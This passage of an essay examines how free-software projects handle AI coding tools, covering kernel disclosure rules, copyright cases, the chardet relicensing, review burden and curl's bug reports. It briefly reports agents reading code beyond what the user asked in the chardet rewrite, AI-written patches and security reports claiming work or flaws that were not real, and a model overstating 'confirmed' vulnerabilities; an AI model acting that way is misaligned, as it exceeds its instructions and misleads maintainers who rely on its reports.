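By October, Levin wanted to drop the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried it, though developers believed AI use was much higher. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Laurent Pinchart replied that a project should state what it expects even if some people won't comply. He lost the argument, and the current documentation on coding assistants no longer mentions the tag.

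Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but contributors can now explain this in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether generated code caused them. That is a loss, though a tag that most people left off would have been poor evidence anyway.

### Ptacek, Sanfilippo and Willison

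Programmers who are enthusiastic about the models make the bolder claim that the models give hackers more of what they always wanted from computers. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher at the hosting company Fly.io, wrote one of the most widely read versions, "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", in June 2025. He thought many sceptics had tried pasting code out of a chatbot and given up. A coding agent reads the existing code, compiles what it writes, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, so an invented function rarely remains in the code. He argued that most programming is tedious and that agents can do a large share of it. Some people worry that nobody will understand the result, and he answered that developers have always been responsible for what they merge.

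Ptacek had little patience with complaints about copying. No profession, he wrote, had shown "more contempt for intellectual property" than software developers. That is a fair reply to a programmer who spent years downloading pirated films, but not to Debian's volunteers, who check the licence of every program they distribute. Ptacek limited his case to software. He was inclined to believe the sceptics about art and music, and he thought it was a mistake for executives to order their staff to use AI.

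Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis, came to a similar conclusion with more regret. In "Don't fall into the anti-AI hype" (January 2026), he wrote that he loved writing software line by line and did not want AI to succeed economically. But a coding agent had just reproduced some of his recent work on Redis from its design document in about twenty minutes. It had also taken about five minutes to write a 700-line library for running a small language model. He concluded that for most projects, writing the code oneself no longer made sense except for fun.

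Sanfilippo was glad that companies had trained models on his code. He saw this as continuing his life's work of making code and knowledge available to everyone, and expected AI to help small teams compete with large companies, as open source had in the 1990s. He also thought the technology was too important to leave to a few companies, and wanted voters to choose governments that would support people who lost their jobs. His politics are fairly close to Dale Carrico's, though he doesn't call himself a technoprogressive.

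Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, has argued since 2023 that AI models make him more ambitious. He often used to drop ideas that would take a day of learning an unfamiliar language or library. With a model's help, many of those ideas take about an hour, which he is willing to spend. He thinks vibe coding is fine for small personal tools that can't hurt anyone. For serious work, his rule is to commit only code that he could explain to somebody else.

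All three had decades of experience before they used a model. Sanfilippo's agent worked from a document that only someone who knew Redis well could have written, and Willison can tell when an explanation is flawed. Their essays are good evidence that models help expert programmers do more, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

### People who could never program

Willison also thinks that everyone should be able to automate the tedious parts of their lives without a computer science degree. Hackers have long hoped for this, and free software never fully achieved it. Stallman could have fixed the printer at MIT if he had been given its source code, but most printer owners could not have done the same. They have needed a programmer to make use of their freedom to study and change a program. With a coding agent, some of them can now make the change themselves.

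Denver Gingerich of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, wants the movement to welcome these people. In *Eternal November*, Gingerich (2026) compares their arrival to what happened on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New students joined every September and gradually learned its customs, but in 1993 newcomers began arriving faster than anyone could teach them. Many old members left, but the newcomers gained a great deal, and new customs emerged. Gingerich dates the current influx from November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents became much more useful.

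He admits that the newcomers' code isn't good, calling slop "at best, raw material" for a real contribution. He wants experienced developers to teach people how to write software that others can maintain, and to recognise when someone only needs a program for private use, in which case maintainability may not matter.

Gingerich and Codeberg agree about much of what is happening. People used to offer their changes to the original project partly because keeping a private version up to date took so much work. A model can now reapply those changes to each new release, so people have less reason to contribute. Codeberg sees this as a threat to free software. Gingerich writes, "And we should be ok with that!" The four freedoms support his position, since they protect a user's right to change a program and have never obliged anyone to share the result. But they don't address Codeberg's worry about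 who will write the shared program that everybody's private version starts from.

Some developers were happy to welcome people who had started with AI, as Gingerich wanted, but thought he conceded too much when he suggested bringing AI into their own way of working. That distinction seems reasonable, because a project can teach newcomers to read code, write a useful bug report and work with other people whatever tools they started with. The Software Freedom Conservancy itself is not a strong advocate of the models. It came to think that outright bans, as the only approach, were "no longer a good strategic choice".

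### Whether refusal betrays hacker culture

Some defenders of AI say that people who refuse to use it aren't really hackers. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter complained that enthusiasm for AI had spread "even into progressive hacker circles". Another replied that "hacker circles didn't always have this 'progressive' luddite mentality", and that the people who held it had replaced hacker culture with something else.

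This argument has some merit. The MIT hackers would surely have stayed up all night using a coding agent. Bob Wagner, who used the TX-0 to do homework meant for a calculator, did not think using a computer was cheating. Judging a patch without asking how its author made it also fits Levy's fourth tenet, that hackers should be judged only by their hacking.

But some hackers have long refused useful technology on principle. Stallman has turned down proprietary programs for more than forty years, however well they worked. The Hands-On Imperative also makes it hard to claim that the whole hacker tradition supports AI, because customers can't take apart a model that runs on a company's servers.

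The best answer in the thread came from a commenter who agreed that hacker culture had decayed but blamed business. They argued that programmers had already begun to judge one another by where they had worked, and to value a program by its effect on the company's results. "We sold out the culture," they wrote, "which paved the way for it to be hollowed out by LLMs." This fits the history of the open source campaign, although it makes the years before the campaign sound purer than they were.

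Others in the discussion also thought that business had spoiled the fun, but hoped AI might bring some of it back. One had seen more "useless but fun" projects in the past year, because people could finish them in an afternoon instead of a week. The TX-0 hackers had both the craft that some commenters wanted back and the play that others did. When they competed to write the shortest code, the slowness of the work was part of the pleasure. Sanfilippo's pleasure was in building things, and he still finds it when he builds with AI.

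### Andreessen's manifesto

Critics often suspect that anyone who defends AI is a techno-optimist. The best-known statement of techno-optimism is Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from October 2023. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, and his investment firm owns stakes in many AI companies.

Andreessen argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep growing indefinitely. He thinks markets should decide how to develop it, because no central planner knows enough. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. Because he believes AI can save lives, he calls deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He lists tech ethics, sustainability, and trust and safety among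 the ideas he considers enemies, and says that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

Nordhaus's estimate covers society as a whole, so it would have been much the same even if Yorkshire's croppers had lost everything while buyers of cheaper cloth gained many times what the mill owners did. Andreessen mostly relies on new jobs and rising wages to address such losses, which is the economists' old answer to the Luddites.

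Projects that permit AI need almost none of this. Debian's winning text says that AI can make volunteers more productive, but it doesn't mention markets or growth, and someone who loathes Andreessen could vote for it. Bécue began his proposal by refusing to endorse or recommend AI, and he supported permitting it mainly because he thought a ban would fail. Brauner didn't want the kernel's history to advertise the companies' models.

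Torvalds is the hardest to classify. In a July 2026 message that Willison (2026) quotes, he called AI "clearly a useful" tool and told kernel developers who objected that they could start their own version of Linux or walk away. He was speaking as the head of the project and did not sound neutral, but he left open how the economics of AI would turn out, the question on which Andreessen is most certain.

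### Table saws, compilers and subcontractors

Defenders of AI usually compare it to a tool that nobody now objects to. When kernel developers debated the disclosure tag in October, Torvalds sarcastically proposed banning compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, so that everyone would have to prove they understood assembly language. The programmer Vivek Haldar describes AI models as the next step in a long history of automating the lower levels of programming. He recalls that in 2005 the writer Charles Petzold asked whether Microsoft's programming tools, which completed names automatically, rotted the mind.

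Kernel developers were using AI in the wider sense long before chatbots, which also supports the comparison. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026), the kernel developer Ted Ts'o notes that maintainers were using neural networks by 2018 to find bug fixes worth copying into older, stable versions of Linux. A strict ban on code that had ever involved AI would force Debian to return to the kernel it used in 2015. That is a good argument against a carelessly worded ban, but none of the bans on generated code target software that only sorts patches people have written.

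Comparing AI coding tools to compilers is weaker than it first appears. A programming language has defined rules, so programmers can rely on a compiler without reading its output. A request in English leaves many decisions open, and a model may resolve them differently each time. Programmers also keep their source code and treat the compiler's output as disposable, whereas with a coding agent they usually keep the generated code and forget the conversation that produced it. The Linux kernel's guidelines ask contributors to include or summarise their prompts, but the next maintainer will still have to work on the code.

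One Hacker News commenter compared AI to a table saw and said that nobody should despise a craftsman for using one. Another answered that a person who has a model write the program is more like a carpenter who gives the job to a subcontractor, and deserves no credit for the craft. Ptacek had already more or less accepted this point, writing that he enjoys woodworking but buys a table if he needs one for his office.

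Whether a model is more like a saw or a subcontractor depends on how much it does. A programmer who lets Copilot finish a line is using it like a saw. An agent that reads a bug report, finds the cause, writes a fix and tests it has done a subcontractor's work. Hildenbrand (2026) made this point during the kernel's July debate by suggesting labels for different amounts of help, ranging from translating the message that describes a change to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

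Haldar defends even the far end of that range. The artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people often carried out, and the drawings are still his. The example is useful for deciding who deserves credit, but less useful to a maintainer, who also needs someone to understand why the program works and fix it when it doesn't.

Some teams have stopped expecting anyone to read the code. In February 2026 Willison described a group at the security company StrongDM whose rules forbade people to write or review code. The group's engineers write specifications and test scenarios, keep the scenarios where the coding agents can't see them, and judge the software by how it behaves. This may work well for a company that controls the whole product and pays for the testing, but it would break the rules of Debian and the Linux kernel, which require people to understand what they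 submit.

The subcontractor comparison fails for a different reason, because a subcontractor can sign a contract, be sued and learn from the job. An agent can't take the blame for anything. The kernel's documentation treats an agent as something between a tool and a colleague, with instructions that a tool like a table saw wouldn't need. The page on coding assistants lists nine steps for an assistant looking for bugs, including reading the documentation, trying to reproduce the bug, testing the fix and stating plainly what it could not do. The assistant "must never send anything itself".

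Projects can allow AI and hold contributors responsible for what they submit without relying on the tool analogy, since a builder answers to the client for a subcontractor's work as well as their own. But this approach depends on contributors reading what they sign off on. Those who read every line lose some of the time the agent saved them, and the temptation to skim grows as agents make fewer mistakes. Even a correct patch that its author understands leaves open Loris Cro's question of whether the author will still be around to help next year.

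## Whether language models respect software freedom

A contributor can check every line of a model's patch and still not know whose code the model learned it from. Many hackers think AI companies infringed their copyright by training on their code. This can seem inconsistent with Levy's second tenet, that all information should be free, and with hackers' opposition to copyright owners in the protests over DVDs and electronic books.

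For supporters of copyleft the complaint is consistent, because copyleft uses copyright to keep code free. When Sweden's Pirate Party wanted to cut copyright to five years, Stallman objected in 2009 that companies could then put five-year-old GPL programs into proprietary products, while their own source code could stay secret even after its copyright expired. He would have accepted the change if companies had to deposit their source code for later release. He valued copyright only where it protected users' freedom, and a company that trains on GPL code and keeps the model to itself gives users no freedom in return.

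Programmers become inconsistent when they ask for more copyright than copyleft needs. GNU reimplemented Unix, and many free-software developers sided with Google when Oracle sued it for copying parts of Java's programming interface. A rule against learning from code and then writing something similar would have threatened both GNU and Google's work. The programmers who sued GitHub over Copilot relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which the FBI had arrested Dmitry Sklyarov. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had supported Sklyarov, argued against the programmers. Mullin (2026) called their defeat "a big win" in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, published on the EFF's website.

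### Training on copyleft code

The anonymous programmers in that case, *Doe v. GitHub*, sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. They had published code under licences that mostly required any copy to include the author's name and copyright notice. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without the name or notice. They relied on section 1202 of the DMCA, which forbids removing copyright information from a work and sets a minimum penalty of $2,500 per violation. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, which American authors can do only after registering their work.

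On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the DMCA claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Judge Eric Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so had the right to sue. But he held that Copilot doesn't remove copyright information, because it creates new works that never contained it. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped the information out before training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it, in effect treating their complaint as not being about training.

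It seems odd to call a nearly exact copy a new work. The court left some room for such cases, according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting GitHub. Close similarity can still be evidence that somebody removed the information from an existing copy.

Two claims for breach of contract remain before the lower court. In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, said the appeals court had not decided whether the companies honoured the programmers' licences. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy added that the ruling leaves open whether generating code can infringe copyright. After almost four years, the best-known lawsuit over training on free software has not settled whether such training is legal.

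The GPL's conditions apply only to distribution, so a company that trained a model on GPL code without releasing anything would probably not breach them. It might breach them later if it published the model's weights and these counted as containing a copy of the code, or if the model output a recognisable piece of a GPL program to a customer. Companies that keep their weights secret avoid the first risk, so copyleft may be a bigger legal threat to the open-weight models that free-software developers prefer.

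European trial courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. A London judge held that the weights of an image generator did not store the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. If the Munich court's reasoning applies to code, anyone who publishes a model that has memorised GPL functions may be distributing those functions.

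In the United States the main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge found that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the authors lost largely because they offered too little evidence of market harm.

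The Third Circuit, an appeals court, ruled the other way in September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of points of law) in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The court held that the headnotes were protected and that Ross had infringed their copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that nobody can own an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Merger matters a great deal for software because there may be only a few sensible ways to write a short function.

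The Ross decision would help a copyleft author most if a model's output competed directly with the author's program. Its reach is uncertain because the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross has also asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

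Authors who give their programs away may still have a market to harm. In 2008 another American appeals court, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, enforced the conditions of an open source licence and recognised that authors can benefit economically from sharing code without charging for it. A copyleft author could argue that users must share their improvements in exchange for the code, and that AI companies haven't done so. No court has yet ruled on that argument in a case about training.

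Code hosts face less legal risk. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider isn't liable for its users' infringement unless it intended to contribute to that infringement (Help Net Security, *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*, 2026). A host such as Codeberg is therefore unlikely to be liable in the United States merely because someone uploads generated code that turns out to be a copy.

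### Copyright in generated code

American copyright law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. The case didn't establish how much a person must contribute. The US Copyright Office says that prompts alone usually give a user too little control to make them an author, but that people can own what they add by editing, selecting and arranging a model's output.

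On that view, a programmer who asks an agent for a whole module and accepts the result probably owns none of it. This hardly matters under a permissive licence, which requires little more than credit. But copyleft depends on a copyright owner being able to refuse permission to use the code, and this code would have no owner.

The Linux kernel is in no immediate danger, because it contains 35 years of human work and a company can't realistically separate out the generated parts. A new project written mostly by agents can adopt the GPL, but a company might be free to take most of its code and ignore the licence. To enforce the licence, the project's owner would have to show that the company took something a person wrote. The kernel's abandoned "Assisted-by" tag would have provided some evidence of human authorship, but companies could also have used it to find the code to take.

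A developer posting as Foxboron said that American courts were leaning towards treating AI-generated code as uncopyrightable. Another developer doubted that this ruled out a licence violation. The doubt was justified, because if a model reproduces a GPL function exactly, the original author still owns that function, even though the person who prompted the model owns nothing.

Open source projects have dealt unevenly with the licensing of AI-generated code. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six open source organisations. The Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation give detailed advice on licensing but don't require anyone to understand generated code. SymPy and matplotlib, two Python projects, do require this but have no licensing rules specific to AI.

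The Linux Foundation also tells contributors to check their AI tool's terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. A free software licence could not include such a restriction, because freedom 0 lets users run a program for any purpose. The terms bind the customer but not everyone who later receives the code, so they probably don't make the code unfree. They still limit what its author may do with it.

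### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's code in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder form of copyleft. Proprietary programs may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a changed version must keep it free. Dan Blanchard took over as maintainer in 2012, and people now download chardet more than 130 million times a month. Its licence had kept it out of Python's standard library. Changing a licence usually requires the consent of every contributor, as *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) notes, and getting that consent is nearly impossible for old projects.

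In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet, which Anthropic's Claude had written in five days, under the permissive MIT licence. Pilgrim, who had left public life online in 2011, returned to object. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes his argument that this was not a "clean room" implementation because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code. In a clean room, one team studies a program and writes a specification, which a second team that has never seen the program uses to write a new one.

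Blanchard replied that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". That turned out to be only partly true. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, later went through the transcripts and published a list of what Claude had seen:

- He had directed Claude to three old files containing encoding data, language data and a script for preparing training data. By his account, he had written nearly all of them himself.
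- Claude looked up the names and parameters of functions in older versions so that it could compare their speed.
- On 27 February, agents working under Claude read the old program's main detector file in full, without his asking. Version records attribute 32 of its 567 lines to Pilgrim. Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier.
- Claude's training data included chardet. It could describe the old design from memory in considerable detail, with some mistakes.

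The new program is nevertheless very different. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names, found an average similarity of 0.04 per cent between versions 6 and 7, whereas most earlier versions were over 80 per cent similar to the one before. Version 7 puts text through twelve steps in sequence, while the old program ran many detectors side by side. It is also 41 times faster, by Blanchard's measurement, and more accurate.

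Corbet points out that similarity scores alone can't determine whether a program is a derived work. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the score would be low, but most people would still consider the result a derived work. American courts therefore also compare how programs are organised. Under a test from the 1992 case *Computer Associates v. Altai*, they break a program down into levels, from its overall design to its individual lines. They discard whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, facts and standard techniques, and compare what is left.

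Blanchard argues that this test leaves no protected material. The remaining overlaps are mostly routine code and facts about encodings, and detectors written independently at Google and for Firefox use similar methods. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, similarly saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material in it from the old versions.

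Blanchard's process was less clean than he first claimed, but he is probably right about the result. Copyright law doesn't require a clean room, which is mainly a way to prove that nobody copied. No court appears to have tested his argument. He also chose the comparisons himself, although he published the transcripts so that others could check them.

Blanchard might have avoided much of the anger by choosing another name. Corbet suggests that a new module called "detectchar" would have drawn fewer objections. Blanchard wanted existing users to get the faster program automatically, which is a benefit. But the name's reputation came partly from people who had contributed under the LGPL, and he used the name to distribute a program without that licence's protection.

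If Blanchard is right, copyleft protects a program only while complying with the licence is cheaper than rewriting the program. Rewriting used to be expensive enough that many companies complied. Rewriting something like the Linux kernel is still that expensive, since a company would have to write and maintain its own version, but chardet 7 has only about 4,000 lines of Python.

Free-software developers can also use models to rewrite proprietary programs, much as GNU's programmers rewrote Unix. Corbet remarks that the death of copyleft might, ironically, achieve its real goal, the end of copyright. But Stallman's objection to the Swedish proposal applies here too. Anyone can give a model the source code of a free program, while companies can keep theirs secret with or without copyright, so easy rewriting helps companies more.

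### When a model counts as free

Stallman's four freedoms depend on source code, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand. The Open Source Initiative tried to adapt the freedoms to AI in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also let people use, study, change and share the model for any purpose.

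The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI doesn't always require developers to release their training data. The Initiative reasoned that hospitals can't publish patients' records, and that the law may let developers train on a text but not republish it. Very few models would have qualified if the definition had required all the data. Even so, it excludes many well-known models. The Initiative found that the Allen Institute's Olmo complied and that Meta's Llama 2 did not. Llama 2's licence restricts some uses and requires very large companies to ask Meta for permission.

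Critics objected that without a model's training data, people can't fully study or rebuild it, or easily find out whether someone planted something harmful in it. The Free Software Foundation said it would call a machine learning program free only if its training data was free too. Defenders of the definition answer that people usually change a model by training it further, which requires only the weights. This is true, but programmers can also patch a compiled program without its source code, and that doesn't make it free software. The critics have the better argument about what "open source" should mean, but the Initiative was more realistic about what developers could publish.

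In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed that Debian treat any model released without its original training data or training program as failing its free software guidelines, whatever the model's licence. Debian could not have included such a model in "main", the part of its archive reserved for free software, but the proposal left open whether it could go in the "non-free" section. Zhou still called releasing a useful model under a permissive licence "a generous act". Eight people seconded the proposal, but he withdrew it the next month because he thought the project needed more time to consider the question. Debian's 2026 vote was about contributions written with models and did not settle which models count as free.

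The two standards would produce different results. Apertus, the Swiss public model, comes with instructions for reconstructing its training data, which fits the Initiative's approach but might not have satisfied Zhou. EleutherAI's Comma, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, is much more likely to meet both standards.

### Dependence on remote services

Even a model with free weights and data would give users little freedom if they could reach it only through a company's servers. Stallman made this argument about online services in 2010, writing that when people do their own computing on someone else's server, the server's owner controls that computing, even if all the software there is free. A GPL-licensed coding agent that sends every request to a closed model has the same problem, because users can change the agent but not the model that writes the code.

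Linux kernel developers have depended on a proprietary tool before. From 2002 Linus Torvalds managed the kernel's source code with BitKeeper, which its owner let free-software developers use without charge on certain conditions. Some developers objected on principle. In 2005 the owner withdrew the free version after one programmer worked out how to make his own software communicate with BitKeeper's servers. Within weeks Torvalds wrote the first version of a replacement, Git, which most of the world's programmers now use.

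The objectors were right about the danger, but the kernel escaped it because one very good programmer could quickly write a replacement. No single programmer can quickly train a competitive language model. Stallman defended his use of Unix by saying he needed it to write a free replacement, but that defence doesn't help most people who use closed models. It would cover a developer who uses a closed model to build a free one, but not a developer who uses it to fix bugs in a text editor.

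Open-weight models partly respect software freedom. Under a permissive licence, people can run the model for any purpose, copy it, train it further and share the result, which covers freedoms 0, 2 and 3 fairly well. Freedom 1 is only partly met, because people can adapt the model but can't study how its developers made it. Some open-weight licences are not permissive, and Llama 2's restrictions on use conflict with freedom 0.

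Many volunteers can't afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight models and would have to rent it. Renting is still better than relying on a closed model, because several companies can host the same weights, and volunteers who dislike one company's prices or privacy rules can switch to another. Free-software projects have rented web servers in a similar way for decades.

### What would settle the disputes

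*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work. The next important ruling may come from New York, where a judge is considering a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) calls them the "most important opportunity" to resolve the issue and argues that training is fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, has told the judge that training is not fair use, partly because companies can already buy licences for training data.

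A decision there would not necessarily cover copyleft. To settle that question, the owner of a GPL program with a registered copyright would probably have to sue over code that a model reproduced, and the court would have to decide whether supplying the code or publishing the model's weights triggers the licence's conditions. A ruling on the remaining contract claims against GitHub could settle part of this sooner.

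Better tools could prevent some of these lawsuits. GitHub offers a filter that checks Copilot's suggestions against public code, and the Allen Institute for AI has a tool that traces Olmo's answers to matching text in its training data. If every coding agent reported close matches and their licences, contributors could give credit or discard the code. Such tools would not detect code that reproduced a program's structure in different words.

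Courts could clarify who owns generated code if someone tried to enforce the GPL against a company that had taken only the generated parts of a program. For rewrites like chardet's, courts would need to decide how much of a program's structure copyright protects when a model has learned the original. Developers could avoid that question by using a model that was not trained on the original, which would be close to a real clean room. To prove it, they would need fully documented training data, which no closed model offers.

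Debian could vote on a proposal like Zhou's to decide what it will accept as a free model. Ending the dependence on remote services would require a capable model that has open data and runs on hardware volunteers can afford.

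## What language models cost volunteer projects

Courts may take years to settle who owns generated code, but maintainers have to decide now what to do with the patches they receive. Language models have made patches much quicker to write but not to review, so maintainers spend more time reviewing them. Many of the rules described so far, from Zig's ban to the Linux kernel's guidelines, respond to this change.

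### Why review became the bottleneck

Suppose a project's contributors can give it a total of 40 hours a week, and its maintainers have 10 hours a week for review. Writing a change takes eight hours by hand or one hour with a model, and reviewing it takes an hour either way. Sixty per cent of the handwritten changes are good enough to merge.

| Each week | By hand | With a model, 60% good | With a model, 20% good |
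|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Changes reviewed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Changes merged | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Changes left unread | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If quality stays the same, the project merges twice as many changes as before, but its maintainers lose the five hours they had left for their own programming. If only one generated change in five is good, they spend twice as long reviewing and merge fewer changes than before. The project merges more than before as long as more than 30 per cent of the generated changes are good. If each review took only 15 minutes, the maintainers could review all 40 changes and merge eight, even at the lower quality.

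These numbers are invented, but many maintainers describe something like the last column. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the AI rules of 67 prominent open source projects and communities, and found that maintainers' most consistent complaint about generated code was the burden of reviewing it. The developers of FastAPI, a Python web framework, call low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". The developers of Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, received changes that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". Yang and colleagues chose only projects with AI rules, so their study can't show how many others have the same problem. The documents they analysed also record only what maintainers complain about, not how many hours they lose.

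Some projects have closed to outside contributors. The developers of tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped taking outside pull requests until GitHub offers better ways to manage them. Jazzband, a collective that maintained Python packages, let any member change its projects' code, but its organisers decided that AI spam had made this "untenable", according to *The Slopocalypse*. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Jeff Geerling, who manages more than 300 open source projects, describes a rise in AI slop and notes that GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests altogether.

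### The 19,000-line pull request

Careful experts who use language models can also create a lot of work for reviewers. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) reports that Matteo Collina, a member of the Node.js technical committee, proposed adding about 19,000 lines of code to the project in January 2026. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and his addition would let them treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. He built it over Christmas with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and disclosed that he had used it. He designed the architecture himself and checked every line. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, each reviewer who also checked every line would need nearly 48 hours.

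In March Fedor Indutny, a longtime contributor, started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which asked the committee to vote against AI-assisted development and refuse generated rewrites of Node.js's internals. More than 80 developers signed, by Yang and colleagues' count, and a copy on Change.org shows 167 signatures. They objected to how companies had obtained training data and feared that contributors would understand the code less well. They also wanted reviewers to be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a subscription. No project requires handwritten code to be reproducible, but the signatories had noticed a real inequality, because a volunteer without an agent would have to check by hand what Collina had produced with one.

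In his reply, *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), Collina compares Claude Code to his grandmother's pasta machine, which nobody thought made the pasta any less hers. As a founder and a parent, he would never have had time to write the file system by hand. But he agrees that AI "shifts the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it". The two sides therefore disagreed less about who has to do the extra work than about whether the feature justified it. Node.js users on Reddit mostly supported AI but disliked pull requests of more than 10,000 lines, according to Node Weekly (2026). Size seems the better objection, since a handwritten change that large would be nearly as hard to review, though much rarer.

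Node.js added a virtual file system in version 26.4.0, according to *Virtual File System*. Node.js still labels it experimental, and users have to switch it on.

### curl and its bug bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data over networks that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. From 2019 the project paid bounties for finding security flaws, spending more than $100,000 on 87 real ones. In 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that he would immediately ban anyone who sent in AI slop. OSnews quotes his complaint that curl had not received "a single valid security report done with AI help". That year fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, down from about one in seven. Bad security reports are worse than bad patches because maintainers have to drop other work to investigate them.

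curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. According to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the money gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg also moved the reports to GitHub from HackerOne, a service for handling them. He wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that this was a mistake, and he moved them back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

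By then he had begun to change his mind about AI. In August 2025 a Google team sent curl its first accurate report that seemed to have relied on AI. The next month a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a long list of suspected bugs he had found mostly with an AI code analyser, and curl's developers made about 50 fixes from the first batch. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes Stenberg's February keynote at the FOSDEM conference, in which he discussed both the junk reports and the flaws that only AI tools had caught. By May such tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year.

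From March the junk reports almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that the reports are now "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", and that all of them involve AI. They arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Roughly 15 per cent described real vulnerabilities and another 43 per cent described ordinary bugs. Opponents of AI tell him to ignore such reports. He answers that a real flaw endangers curl's users no matter how it was found.

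Removing the reward may have driven away some of the people who sent junk, but better models were probably the main reason for the change. Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. But *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) describes a Node.js meeting that April where the security team, despite having paused its own bounty, was still struggling with duplicates and ordinary bugs reported as severe threats.

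The flaws in curl were real but mostly minor. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned the code in May, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's developers accepted only one. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing, but he rated AI analysers far above older code analysers. A wider search followed, and the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in curl since 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In October, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, the project brought a release forward to fix a flaw he rated high severity, only the third such flaw since 2021.

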